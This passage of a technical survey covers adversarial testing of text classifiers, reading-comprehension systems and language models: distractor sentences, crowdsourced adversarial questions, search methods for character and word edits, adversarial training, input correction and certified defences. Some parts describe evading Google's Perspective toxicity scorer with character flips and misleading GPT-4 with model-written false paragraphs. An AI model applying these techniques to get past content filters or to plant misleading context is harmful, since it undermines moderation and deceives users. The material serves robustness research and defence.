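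AddSent replaces most of these queries with human work. For each question, five crowdworkers edit the draft sentence, and three others each check up to five versions. The system under test then receives at most five queries. For 1,000 questions, this means up to 5,000 edits, 15,000 judgements and 5,000 queries.

The human work doesn't have to be repeated for each system. Testing sixteen systems on 1,000 questions takes at most 80,000 queries and no further writing. But the labour grows with the number of questions, and preparing distractors for all of SQuAD's roughly 88,000 training questions would take up to 440,000 edits and 1.3 million judgements. Jia and Liang left out the crowdworkers when they made distractors for training.

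### Writing questions against a live model

People can also write new questions while a model answers them, and keep the ones it gets wrong. Because these questions are new rather than altered, the tester has no original score for comparison and must check separately that people can answer them.

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) collected 36,000 questions this way. A crowdworker read a passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer. If the model's answer had an F1 score above 40 against the highlighted answer, the question had not beaten the model and the worker tried again. Each task paid $2.00 and asked for up to five questions that beat the model. The last column of the table gives the share of validation and test questions that at least one of three other people answered correctly.

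| Model | Attempts that beat it | Mean time per task | Questions people could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 552 seconds | 87.95% |
| BERT | 47.1% | 722 seconds | 85.41% |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 686 seconds | 82.63% |

Each question took about two minutes if every task produced five, and the workers earned between $10 and $13 an hour. The whole project cost about $27,000, or 75 cents per question, including training and checking. But three extra people tried to answer only the 6,000 validation and test questions, so checking every question this way would raise the cost per question. Workers failed more often against stronger models, and other people could answer fewer of the resulting questions.

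Bartolo and colleagues spent part of the budget on supervising the workers. They reviewed a sample of each worker's tasks by hand, for example 11 tasks from someone who had completed 100. If fewer than 80% of the sample was acceptable, they discarded all of that person's work. Restricting the tasks to workers with the platform's "Master" qualification slowed collection by nearly 90% without substantially changing quality.

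Specialists working against a later model took much longer. For *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) wrote 100 questions themselves, and the platform counted 45 as successes. The times below are totals for everyone in a session.

| People in the session | Successes | Working time per success |
|---|---|---|
| One | 21 | 26 minutes |
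| Two | 19 | 46 minutes |
| Three | 5 | 74 minutes |

Working together hardly changed the elapsed time per success, which was about 23 minutes for two people and about 25 for three, so it roughly doubled or tripled the labour. The sample is small, and the groups had different members from one session to the next.

Romero Diaz and colleagues took about ten times as long per success as the crowdworkers, but the times don't compare specialists with crowdworkers directly. The specialists faced a stronger model, and for each success they also had to explain the question and suggest why the model had failed. The scoring rule also lengthened their times. When they asked what a film producer was working on, the model answered "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", although the correct answer was a sequel to that film. The two answers share enough words to pass the F1 threshold of 40, so the platform counted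 the model as right. Counting the ten successes hidden by this kind of problem would reduce the time for one person working alone from 26 minutes to 21.

Some writers will work without a fee. For *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) recruited 115 trivia enthusiasts, who wrote 1,213 questions for Quizbowl, a competition in which players may interrupt a question as soon as they know the answer. The writers saw the model's five best guesses and the words that had influenced it most. They had no time limit, and they received a prize if organisers read their question at a live match. This approach requires a community that already writes such questions for fun.

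The questions were harder for models, including ones the writers had not targeted, but not for people. Players answered 89.7% of a sample of 60 correctly, compared with 84.2% of 60 ordinary questions, a difference that could be due to chance. A leading system had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions, but a comparable team beat the same system 300–30 on questions written against a simpler search-based system. Questions written against a neural network had less effect on other models and barely affected the search-based system.

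The extra labour also produced more varied questions. In a sample of 100, 38% reworded a familiar clue, 26% used a clue absent from the models' training data, and 25% required several steps of reasoning. AddSent's rules can produce only one kind of test, a sentence that resembles the question.

### Beam search or word ranking

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared search methods while keeping the permitted edits the same. Its tests replaced whole words, but the main result, that some searches need many more queries as texts get longer, also applies to other edits.

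Greedy search tries every replacement for every word before each change. Word ranking, used by DeepWordBug and TextBugger, measures each word's importance once, then changes the most important words first. Suppose a text has 100 words with 10 possible replacements each, and the model errs after 10 changes. Greedy search needs about 10 × 100 × 10 = 10,000 queries. Word ranking needs 100 queries to rank the words and 10 × 10 to try replacements for the top 10, or 200 in total. If the text and the number of changes both double, greedy search needs about 40,000 queries and word ranking 400.

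In the table, W is the number of words, T the number of replacements per word and b the beam width. The last two methods keep a population of p altered texts, which they change and recombine for up to g rounds. Each result is the success rate against BERT on Yelp reviews, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. Each of the three result columns uses a different source of replacements: HowNet, WordNet (both databases of word meanings) or words with similar vectors.

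| Search | Queries grow with | HowNet | WordNet | Similar vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word ranking | W · T | 92.3% (344) | 55.3% (232) | 33.2% (187) |
| Greedy | W² · T | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) | 39.5% (810) |
| Beam search, b = 8 | b · W² · T | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) | 42.7% (5,546) |
| Genetic algorithm | g · p · T | 89.3% (11,015) | 62.1% (8,257) | 37.6% (5,098) |
| Particle swarm | g · p · W · T | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) | 47.2% (20,279) |

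With HowNet replacements, beam search used 58 times as many queries as word ranking and raised the success rate by 3.3 percentage points. The gain was larger in other tests. With WordNet replacements on the same reviews, it was 12 points. On short film reviews with HowNet, beam search succeeded 81.2% of the time with 632 queries, while word ranking succeeded 53.6% of the time with 58 queries. A tester who used only word ranking there would have missed about a third of the failures that beam search found.

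Word ranking may not save any queries on very short texts. Yoo and colleagues tested attacks on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the attacks replaced words with others that had similar vectors, beam search needed 18 queries per success and word ranking needed 22, because the ranking itself used more queries than it saved.

Beam search also changed fewer words. On the Yelp reviews with HowNet, it replaced 2.4% of the words in successful examples, compared with 4.7% for word ranking. Each extra replacement could change the meaning, so word ranking, which takes less computation, may leave more invalid examples for people to remove.

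The two population methods were hard to justify over beam search. The genetic algorithm used more queries in 11 of 15 comparisons and had a higher success rate in only one. Particle swarm search usually did better, by 1.2% on average, but used about six times as many queries.

All these averages leave out failed attacks, which may use more queries because the search continues until it runs out of options. With similar vectors, beam search failed on more than half of the reviews, so the whole test probably used well over 5,546 queries per success. The translation totals from Ebrahimi and colleagues include failures, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

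### Ways to reduce the cost

#### Shortlisting positions

With its usual shortlist of 20 positions, Charmer needs about 1,800 queries per edit for a 200-character text. At that rate, the 3.68 edits it averages on news items would take about 6,700 queries.

The fast version tries new characters at only one position, which takes 472 queries per edit. It needed more edits, 4.85 on average, but the total number of queries would still fall to about 2,300. Against BERT, it reduced the average time per news item from 8.74 seconds to 3.12, but the success rate also fell, from 98.51% to 95.86%. Both versions ran on one graphics processor that handles many candidates at once, so the time falls less than the number of queries.

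Of the 472 queries, 401 are used to test positions, so a shorter list can't save much more. Llama 2 is slower to run, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues searched only the most important tokens, which they found by hiding each token in turn. The attacks took 1.5 to 5.7 seconds on average, depending on the task.

#### Training a network to imitate HotFlip

Gil and colleagues trained a second network to predict the flips that HotFlip would choose. They ran HotFlip on 13,815 toxic comments until the classifier gave the toxic label a probability below 15%. Each flip became a training example, with the text before the flip as the input and the position and new character as the target. The network needs one forward pass per flip and no gradient.

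The imitation network in the table takes 12 milliseconds per flip. It learned from HotFlip+, the slower search that checks many candidates with the classifier. The other times are calculated from the ratios that Gil and colleagues report.

| Search | One flip | One comment, on average | One comment without repeated profanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy HotFlip | 0.07 s | 1.0 s | 0.16 s |
| HotFlip, beam width 5 | 0.26 s | 1.2 s | 0.56 s |
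| HotFlip, beam width 10 | 0.52 s | 2.3 s | 1.1 s |
| HotFlip+ | 2.0 s | 6.5 s | 3.4 s |
| Imitation network | 0.012 s | 0.06 s | 0.02 s |

The imitation network was 19 to 39 times faster than ordinary HotFlip with a beam. It used slightly more flips per comment (5.05, compared with 4.5 for a beam width of 10), but fewer on comments without repeated profanities (1.88, compared with 2.16).

Training the network first requires running the slow search. At 6.5 seconds each, attacking the 13,815 training comments with HotFlip+ would take about 25 hours. Compared with using a beam width of 10, the network would make up those 25 hours only after about 40,000 comments, not counting the time to train it. The network therefore makes sense for producing examples in bulk, but not for a single test of 1,000 texts.

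Testers can also use the network to attack a model they can't search. Gil and colleagues used it to alter 136 toxic comments, choosing the flips using only their own classifier, and submitted the results to Perspective, Google's public toxicity scorer. The average score fell from 0.9 to 0.67, and 42% of the comments dropped from "toxic" to "uncertain" or "non-toxic". The 42% includes comments rated "uncertain", so the share rated "non-toxic" was probably lower.

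#### Reusing results from earlier texts

Most searches don't use results from earlier texts, even if they have already tried the same replacements many times. *BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps a table of how much each replacement lowered the classifier's confidence in earlier attacks. When the same word appears again, the program uses a statistical test to pick the replacements that have worked best and tries only those.

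This reduced the number of queries by 32.6% on average compared with TextFooler. For BERT on Yelp reviews, the number fell from 502 to 347, while the classifier's accuracy after the attack was 1.9% instead of 0.6%. The saving is much smaller than the difference between beam search and word ranking, but a tester can combine it with word ranking. The result for a text may depend on which texts came before it, so a tester should keep the order fixed when comparing models. Lv and colleagues also note that the owner of a public system may notice and block a large number of queries.

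#### Reusing the same phrase

A universal trigger is searched for once, and adding it to another passage then takes no further search. The trigger for "january 2014" had eight free places, and the search kept five versions and tried 20 words in each place for each version. One sweep therefore tests up to 800 triggers, each on a whole batch of questions. With a batch of 100, that would be 80,000 runs of the model, about as many as AddAny might use on 14 difficult questions.

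An approved AddSent sentence belongs to one passage but can be reused to test any number of systems. Approved sentences are therefore more useful than a trigger for comparing many systems on the same passages, while a trigger is more useful for testing one system on many passages.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on access to the model, then on the length of the text and the number of queries the tester can make.

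| Access | Text or task | Method | Cost of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, character-level model | any length | HotFlip, with greedy search first and a beam of 5 for texts that resist it | one forward and one backward pass per edit for each text in the beam |
| Probabilities | one or two sentences | Charmer for character edits, beam search for whole words | tens to thousands of queries |
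| Probabilities | longer texts, or a small budget | word ranking | one query per word, plus the replacements |
| Final answers | reading comprehension | AddSent | up to five queries, five edits and fifteen judgements per question |
| None during the search | reading comprehension | AddOneSent | no queries, but the same human work as AddSent |
| None during the search | classification | examples built against a substitute model | no queries to the tested model, but a lower success rate |

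Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for a text of one or two sentences and word ranking for anything longer than a few sentences. When very few queries are available, ranking the words may use them all up, and replacing words in random order can find more errors. To discover kinds of failure that nobody has thought of, the tester needs people to write questions against the live model and should plan for checking those questions.

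A comparison between two search methods is fair only if both may make the same edits. On the Yelp reviews, the success rate of the same beam search against the same BERT model ranged from 42.7% to 95.6%, depending on which replacements were permitted. Switching from word ranking to beam search under the same rules changed the success rate by only 3 to 12 percentage points. A new method with looser rules can therefore seem to search better just because it has more edits to choose from. Both methods should also have the same limit on queries, and the reported query counts should include the texts on which they failed.

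## Training against the edits and checking that the defence holds

The most direct way to repair a model that fails on altered inputs is adversarial training, which adds such inputs to the training data with their correct answers. The model then usually does much better against the attack it trained on. Testers have to change the attack to find out whether the improvement extends to other attacks. Some defences that looked nearly complete failed after a change as small as moving a distractor sentence from the end of a passage to the beginning.

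### A stronger search than the one in training

HotFlip is fast enough to produce new altered texts throughout training. For each training text, Ebrahimi and colleagues chose all the flips at once from a single gradient, changing 20% of the characters. They used only flips in both training and testing. For comparison, they trained one classifier on random flips and another with a method that adds a little noise to the characters' vectors and never produces a real text.

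| Training | Error on unaltered news items | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random flips | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Noise added to the vectors | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip edits helped most, while training on random flips barely helped. HotFlip training also reduced errors on unaltered text, but only by about 47 of the 7,600 test items, which could be partly chance.

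The attack still succeeded on more than two thirds of the items. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the stronger search used in the test, a beam search that recomputed the gradient after every flip. Suppose a flip in one word does little harm until the attacker also changes another word. The flip's estimated harm on the original text is low, so the one-pass method used in training never picks it, and the model never trains on the pair. Beam search can find the pair because it recomputes the estimate after the other word has changed.

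Training with beam search would close this gap but would take far too long. With a beam of 10 and 20 flips per text, 25 rounds of training on 108,000 texts would take 540 million forward passes and as many backward passes. Testing can use a much stronger search because each test item only has to be attacked once. If Ebrahimi and colleagues had tested with the same one-pass method they used in training, the classifier would probably have looked much safer than it was.

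### Mixed noise in translation

A translation system trained to handle several kinds of typing error can still fail on edits chosen to harm it. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained versions of their translators on different kinds of noise and tested each version on all of them. The "mixed noise" version was trained on real misspellings, keyboard typos and words with their letters in random order. Two others were trained on text with one edit in every word, chosen at random for one version and by gradient for the other. The last version was trained on a mix of gradient edits, real misspellings and scrambled words. The table gives BLEU scores for French.

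| Training | Clean text | Real misspellings | Keyboard typos | Scrambled words | Gradient edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.54 | 19.17 | 12.12 | 4.75 | 5.36 |
| Mixed noise | 34.55 | 30.74 | 32.82 | 34.01 | 7.08 |
| Random edits | 34.48 | 21.59 | 28.48 | 6.82 | 13.60 |
| Gradient edits | 37.15 | 23.65 | 31.18 | 7.78 | 31.94 |
| Gradient edits, misspellings and scrambled words | 37.81 | 30.27 | 29.36 | 34.42 | 30.01 |

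The mixed-noise system scored above 30 on all three kinds of noise it had trained on, but only 7.08 on gradient edits. The German and Czech systems scored 6.14 and 5.89 on gradient edits. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the mixed-noise system, because the attacker edited text that already contained noise, while the ordinary system and both systems trained on gradient edits faced edits to clean text.

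Training on gradient edits also helped against keyboard typos, probably because a keyboard typo is a flip. It hardly helped with scrambled words, which differ from the originals by far more than one edit. Only the combined training gave good scores in every column. With the gradient edits included, it took about three times as long as ordinary training, and it didn't lower the score on clean French text.

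But Ebrahimi and colleagues didn't test even the combined system against a stronger search. They chose the gradient edits in one shot in both training and testing, so the scores of 31.94 and 30.01 are for an attack like the one used in training. The result for the news classifier suggests that a search that recomputes the gradients would do more damage. The tests were also untargeted, so they don't show whether an attacker could still remove one chosen word from the translation.

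### Moving the distractor sentence

Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on the original SQuAD questions and on copies with an uncorrected distractor sentence added to the end of the passage. Its F1 score on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, close to the retrained system's 75.1 on unaltered passages.

Jia and Liang then changed the attack by putting the distractor at the beginning of the passage and using a new set of fake answers, so that "Charles Babbage" replaced "Jeff Dean" as the name for a person. On this test, called AddSentMod, the retrained system scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 for a system without the extra training. Nearly all of the improvement had disappeared. They conclude that the system had probably just learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. Both were easy to learn because the distractor always came last and each type of answer had only one fake.

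#### Varying the position and the fake answer

Wang and Bansal removed both clues from the training data. Their method, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor at a random place in the passage. It takes the fake answer from another SQuAD question with the same type of answer, so the fake answer to a question about a city might be any city in the dataset. Altered examples made up 20% of the training data. The table shows F1 scores for the stronger version of BiDAF.

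| Training | Unaltered | Distractor at end (AddSent) | At beginning | At random place | At beginning, new fake answers (AddSentMod) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

After training with AddSent, moving the distractor to the beginning lowered the system's score by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5.1. The system had relied mostly on the distractor's position. Training with AddSentDiverse made the score almost independent of position and fake answers. On AddSent itself, though, the system scored 2.6 points lower than it did after training with AddSent, so a tester who ran only AddSent would have picked the worse defence.

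When the distractor was always in the same place during training, the system learned to rely on its position. After training with it always as the sixth sentence, the system scored 77.73 with the distractor at the end of the test passage and 64.42 with it at the beginning. Many passages have only about five sentences, so the sixth sentence was often near the end. After training with random placement, the system scored 76.33 with the distractor at the end and 77.38 with it at the beginning.

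Wang and Bansal also gave the system two extra inputs for each word, showing whether a synonym or an antonym of it appeared in the other text (the question or the passage). These inputs raised the AddSent score by about 2 points, with or without AddSentDiverse. When used with AddSentDiverse, they also brought the score on unaltered passages back to 84.49. Of the remaining errors on AddSent, 63.7% were on questions the system got wrong even without a distractor, so better resistance to distractors might not have fixed them.

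The evidence for AddSentDiverse is also limited, because all the tests in the table use AddSent's rules for altering the question and turning it into a statement. They vary only position and fake answers, the two features AddSentDiverse was designed to vary. They therefore don't show how the system would handle a misleading sentence a person wrote from scratch.

#### A recent result without a changed attack

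Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) report that training almost eliminated the effect of AddSent on ELECTRA-base. They trained on a mix of 80% ordinary and 20% AddSent examples, then added a loss that rewards the model for scoring the correct answer above other names, dates or places of the same type in the passage. The table gives exact-match scores.

| Training of ELECTRA-base | Unaltered | AddSent |
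|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.46 | 68.90 |
| With AddSent examples | 89.97 | 88.43 |
| With AddSent examples and the extra loss | 90.73 | 89.89 |

They tested only on AddSent and ordinary SQuAD, not on a modified version of the attack, and left AddOneSent and other adversarial datasets to future work. Jia and Liang's retrained system also looked well protected until they moved the distractor sentence, so the score of 89.89 does not show that ELECTRA-base learned to check what a sentence is about.

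Not testing a changed attack also undermines one of their recommendations. When they added 715 examples with other kinds of distractor to the training data, such as misleading numbers and negated statements, ELECTRA-base's AddSent score fell from 88.43 to 86.12, and they advise prioritising a larger model over more varied data. But training on AddSentDiverse also gave a slightly lower AddSent score than the narrower training did, and its advantage appeared only on the changed attacks.

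A more basic problem is that the model may have been trained on test questions and their answers. AddSent's passages come from SQuAD's development set, and Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh don't explain how they separated training items from test items. They trained on 1,779 AddSent examples, almost exactly half of the 3,560 items in one of their error tables. They also mention 10,570 ordinary training examples, which is exactly the size of the development set. If the training and test questions overlapped, both scores are too high. Overlap would also explain why so little extra training raised the score on unaltered passages by 4.5 points.

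For ELECTRA-small, the same mix raised the AddSent score from 53.99 to 66.57 but lowered the score on unaltered passages from 78.16 to 62.85. With equal amounts of ordinary and AddSent data, both scores fell to about 45. A tester should therefore report the score on unaltered inputs alongside the score under attack.

### Correcting the spelling first

Another defence corrects the input and leaves the classifier unchanged. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, put a second network in front of the classifier to predict the intended word behind each misspelling. For each word, this network receives the first letter, the last letter and how many times each letter appears in between, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" are represented identically. The network also uses the surrounding words.

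The recognizer has a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, so it needs a rule for the rest. Pruthi and colleagues tried three: leave the word as typed, replace it with a neutral word such as "a", or pass it to a second recognizer with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words. When every longer word in a film review had a typo, the first two rules left about 10% of words wrong, the second recognizer left 6.9%, and a conventional spelling corrector left 11.2%.

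They then attacked a BERT sentiment classifier by trying every permitted single edit. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 45.8%. The recognizer restored it to 75%, while adversarial training recovered much less accuracy. The table compares the two defences by type of edit.

| Type of single edit | Accuracy with adversarial training | Accuracy with word recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two letters | 69.2% | 88.3% |
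| Drop a letter | 63.6% | 81.1% |
| Add a letter | 50.0% | 78.0% |

The recognizer that corrects the most words does not always give the best protection. Protection also depends on what Pruthi and colleagues call sensitivity, the number of distinct outputs the recognizer passes to the classifier divided by the number of edits tried. If 200 edits to a sentence lead to only 10 different corrected sentences, the sensitivity is 0.05 and the attacker has 10 chances to fool the classifier. If they lead to 80, the sensitivity is 0.4 and the attacker has 80 chances, even if most of the corrections are good.

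#### Giving similar words the same code

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, reduce the attacker's choices further by replacing every word with a code that it shares with similar words. Any classifier can then train on the codes. The method builds them as follows:

1. List the most frequent words, and link any two that can turn into the same typo. "At" and "aunt" are linked because both can become "aut".
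2. Group the words into clusters, and give each cluster one code.
3. Give each typo the code of the most frequent word it could have come from.
4. Give a single "unknown" code to any string that isn't a typo of a listed word.

Putting all linked words into one cluster gives the most protection, because every typo of a word then has the same code as the word itself. However, this also groups words that are linked only through other words. "At" and "about" share no typo, but both are linked to "abet", so they would have the same code and the classifier couldn't distinguish them. Jones and colleagues therefore also built smaller clusters that separate frequent words, although typos of a rare word such as "abet" can then have more than one code.

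With so few codes per word, it is possible to check every case. Suppose a sentence has ten words with 100 possible typos each, so there are 100¹⁰ ways to misspell all ten. If eight of the words keep the same code under every typo and the other two can each take two codes, the classifier can receive only 2 × 2 = 4 different inputs. Running it on all four shows whether it classifies the sentence correctly under every permitted edit. Repeating this for each text gives the exact robust accuracy, the share of texts classified correctly under every permitted edit.

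A search for damaging edits can give only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because it may miss an edit that works. Averaged over six tasks, with one typo allowed in every word, BERT with robust encodings had an exact robust accuracy of 71.3%. Under a simple greedy attack, BERT with Pruthi and colleagues' recognizer scored 35.3%, and BERT trained on randomly altered text scored 12.2%. A better search could have lowered these two scores, but not the exact figure for robust encodings.

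#### Lifting one restriction

Both defences assume the same restrictions as Charmer's second test on film reviews, which allowed only one edit per word, and only to lowercase letters inside words of at least four letters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked both defences with Charmer, lifting these restrictions one at a time. The table gives attack success rates on film reviews.

| Restriction lifted | Against word recognition | Against robust encodings |
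|---|---|---|
| None | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| Word length | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| One edit per word | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| Last character | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| First character | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Lowercase English letters only | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

Robust encodings went from almost complete protection to almost none when the attacker could use other characters. The fourth step of the method probably explains this. A word such as "deli9htful", which a reader would still recognise, isn't a typo that the method expects, so it gets the "unknown" code and the classifier loses the word. Jones and colleagues' result of 71.3% still holds, but only for the typos they listed.

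The 5.46% rate for repeated edits may be misleadingly low. The first edit to a word usually leaves its code unchanged, so it produces no gain that would lead a greedy search to edit the same word again. A search designed for this defence might do better. Some of the successes in the other rows may also be invalid, since a new first letter can make a different word.

The defences also reduce accuracy on unaltered reviews. BERT alone classified 92.43% of them correctly, compared with 88.53% with the recognizer and 83.94% with robust encodings.

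### From character edits to whole words

Training against one type of edit may give no protection against another. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained one version of BERT on film reviews altered by Charmer, with one character edit per review, and another on reviews with words replaced by TextGrad, a gradient-based attack. They then attacked both versions with Charmer and with TextFooler, which replaces words.

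| Training | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Success of character edits | Success of word replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% |
| Character edits | 87.20% | 20.34% | 95.17% |
| Word replacement | 80.94% | 67.34% | 71.36% |

Training on character edits cut the success of such edits by more than two thirds but had no effect on word replacement. Training on replaced words left the model about as vulnerable to character edits as before. This makes sense because a misspelling produces unfamiliar tokens and a synonym produces an ordinary one, so the model has to learn something different in each case.

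The 20.34% comes from the same attack used in training, again limited to one edit. Charmer normally allows ten edits on film reviews and succeeded against ordinary BERT every time, so the trained model would probably fail more often with ten edits allowed. The word-replacement result is stronger evidence of robustness in one respect, because the test used a different attack (TextFooler) from the one used in training.

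### Proving that no edit will work

However many attacks a tester tries, someone may later find a better one. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof that no edit within a given distance can change the model's answer. Each proof covers one text, so the usual measure is verified accuracy, the share of test items on which the model's answer is both correct and certified.

#### Limiting the effect of one edit

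In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant, a number that limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. Let g(S) be the margin by which the correct class leads another class on text S, and let d(S, S′) be the edit distance to an altered text S′. The constant G satisfies

|g(S) − g(S′)| ≤ G · d(S, S′)

for every possible S′. The number of edits that the prediction is certain to survive is therefore

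k = ⌊g(S) / G⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With several rival classes, the smallest k counts.

The LipsLev method finds G by calculating a limit for each layer of a convolutional network and multiplying the limits. In an invented example, one edit can change the character vectors by at most 2, the convolution can multiply that change by at most 3, and the output layer can multiply it by at most 0.5. Then G is 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3, so a margin of 7.5 guarantees the prediction under any two edits. Edit distance works only for text, so LipsLev measures changes in the lists of vectors that pass between layers with a related distance that also allows insertions and deletions.

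Ordinary training makes G too large for this to be useful. On film reviews, G was between 129 and 2,850, depending on how the method measured vector length, and the method could not certify any reviews. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by its limit during training, which keeps G at 1 or below. This made certificates possible but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 86–89% to 63–67%.

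On AG's News, the certified classifier correctly labelled 74.80% of unaltered items, compared with over 90% for the classifier in the HotFlip tests. The table shows how many items the certified classifier still got right under attack.

| | Any one edit | Any two edits |
|---|---|---|
| Certified by LipsLev | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| Correct after trying every edit | 62.07% | too many to try |
| Correct under Charmer's attack | 62.20% | 46.47% |

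For one edit, the true figure is 62.07%, so LipsLev failed to certify more than a third of the items that were safe. Charmer missed almost none of the harmful edits. For two edits, the true figure is between 13.93% and 46.47%. The certificate's advantage is speed, since LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second per item, while trying every single edit took about 29 seconds.

LipsLev doesn't yet work for current language models. It can't bound how much an edit changes a tokenizer's output. Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and most later language models, also have no finite Lipschitz constant without changes to their design.

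#### Deleting words at random

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, avoid this problem by treating the model as a black box. Their method deletes each word of a text with a fixed probability, asks the model to classify what is left, and repeats this thousands of times. It then returns the class the model chose most often. They first train the model on texts with deleted words, because it has to classify texts with few words left. At a deletion rate of 80%, it sees only about eight words of an average news item.

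The certificate depends on the chance that the deletions remove everything the attacker changed. If an attacker replaces r words, the probability that all of them disappear is pʳ. In that case the model reads exactly what it would have read without the attack. The attack can therefore change each class's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ, and the winning class is safe if its lead over the runner-up is greater than

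2(1 − pʳ)

The same limit covers any mix of r replaced, inserted and deleted words. For p = 0.8, the required lead is 0.40 for one word, 0.72 for two and 0.976 for three. If the winning class has 90% of the votes and the runner-up has 5%, the lead is 0.85 and the certificate covers two words. A higher deletion rate allows certificates to cover more words but leaves the model with fewer words as input.

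On AG's News, RoBERTa classified 93.33% of unaltered items correctly with this defence and 94.84% without it. The median certificate covered two words. On a set of spam emails, with a deletion rate of 90%, the median was six words, the most that this rate allows. The method estimates the vote shares from a sample, so each certificate holds with 95% confidence.

These distances count whole words, so they aren't comparable with LipsLev's character edits. A certificate for two words covers any misspelling of any two words. But a space inserted into a word counts as two edits, because it changes one word and adds another.

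A certificate also covers edits that should change the answer, such as deleting "not" from a film review. Huang and colleagues point out that sentiment can depend on a single word, while tasks such as detecting fake news usually depend on the text as a whole. Certificates for word edits therefore make more sense for tasks like fake news detection.

Huang and colleagues also ran ordinary attacks, which can succeed beyond the certified distance. On AG's News, the defence raised accuracy under DeepWordBug from 43.5% to 56.9%, and it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 22.1% to 56.1%. However, they stopped any attack still running after ten minutes and counted it as a failure. The defended model has to classify 100 shortened texts for every query, so an attacker can make far fewer queries within the limit. On a set of long news articles, accuracy under an attack called Clare was 93.2%, the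 same as on unaltered text, because every attack ran out of time.

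## Distracting text in a language model's prompt

A language model often receives a question together with other text, such as search results, earlier messages or long documents. A distractor test can therefore add whole documents instead of one sentence, and it must score free-text answers. In 2026 tests, unrelated text barely changed the average scores of some leading models, though it changed their answers to particular questions. Text that resembled the question usually hurt performance more.

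### Scoring free text

The systems that Jia and Liang tested copied their answers from the passage, but a language model might write "The quarterback who was 38 in that game was John Elway." This answer is correct, but only two of its ten scored words match the reference, so its F1 score is 33. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* shows the same problem in practice. When Llama-2-13B reasoned step by step, its recall rose from 57.5 to 59.9, but its longer answers lowered its F1 score from 50.8 to 47.9. A distractor that only makes a model's answers longer can therefore lower its F1 score and appear to have misled it.

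Many testers now have a second language model judge the answers. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge the question, the reference answer and rules for treating different units or list orders as equivalent. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) tells its judge to accept synonyms and longer or shorter names, but to reject answers that add false information. Under that rule, "John Elway or Jeff Dean" is wrong even though it contains the correct name. Judges make mistakes, so a tester should check some verdicts by hand, especially those that change when the distractor is added.

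### Test items in the training data

AddSent has been public since 2017, so a language model may have trained on its passages and answers. Even a model that never saw them may know the facts. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, searched an open training corpus of 97 million web documents for answers to the questions in SQuAD's development set. They found a document that answered the question in 70.9% of cases. Small models trained on this corpus answered up to 16.7% of those questions exactly without seeing a passage.

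A model that has learned from its training data that John Elway played in Super Bowl XXXIII can answer a question about him without using the passage or the distractor, which makes it look more robust than it is. To check for this, a tester can ask each question without the passage and report separately on those the model answers correctly. New questions about invented facts avoid the problem as long as they stay out of training data.

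### Distractors written by a model

*Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* used GPT-4 to write false paragraphs for questions that require combining two texts. One question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 driving game by Bally Midway. The first text identifies the game as Spy Hunter, and the second names Adam Dawes as the creator of the remake. GPT-4 answered correctly until the prompt also included two invented paragraphs, one about an Atari game called Road Blaster and one about its 2003 remake by Jonathan Fields. It then answered "Jonathan Fields".

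To make such paragraphs, the method splits the question into two simpler ones and changes a detail, for example from "home games" to "playoff games". GPT-4 then writes a pair of paragraphs that answer the altered questions. These paragraphs replace irrelevant ones already in the prompt, so the number of paragraphs stays the same.

Two false paragraphs lowered GPT-4's F1 score from 87.1 to 79.9. Four lowered it from 91.1 to 77.0 on different questions. These paragraphs also lowered the scores of three open models from Llama 2 and Mixtral, but an older attack, which added paragraphs worded like the question, did not. A test that only copies the question's wording may therefore miss weaknesses in newer models.

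Manual checks found no contradictions in 100 examples with changed names. They found 13 in 132 examples with other changed words, and the study discarded those 13. Five people then answered 49 of the altered questions, with an average accuracy of 70.6%. They did not answer the unaltered versions, so this figure doesn't measure how much the false paragraphs misled them.

### Building a test

A tester can build a distractor test for a language model as follows:

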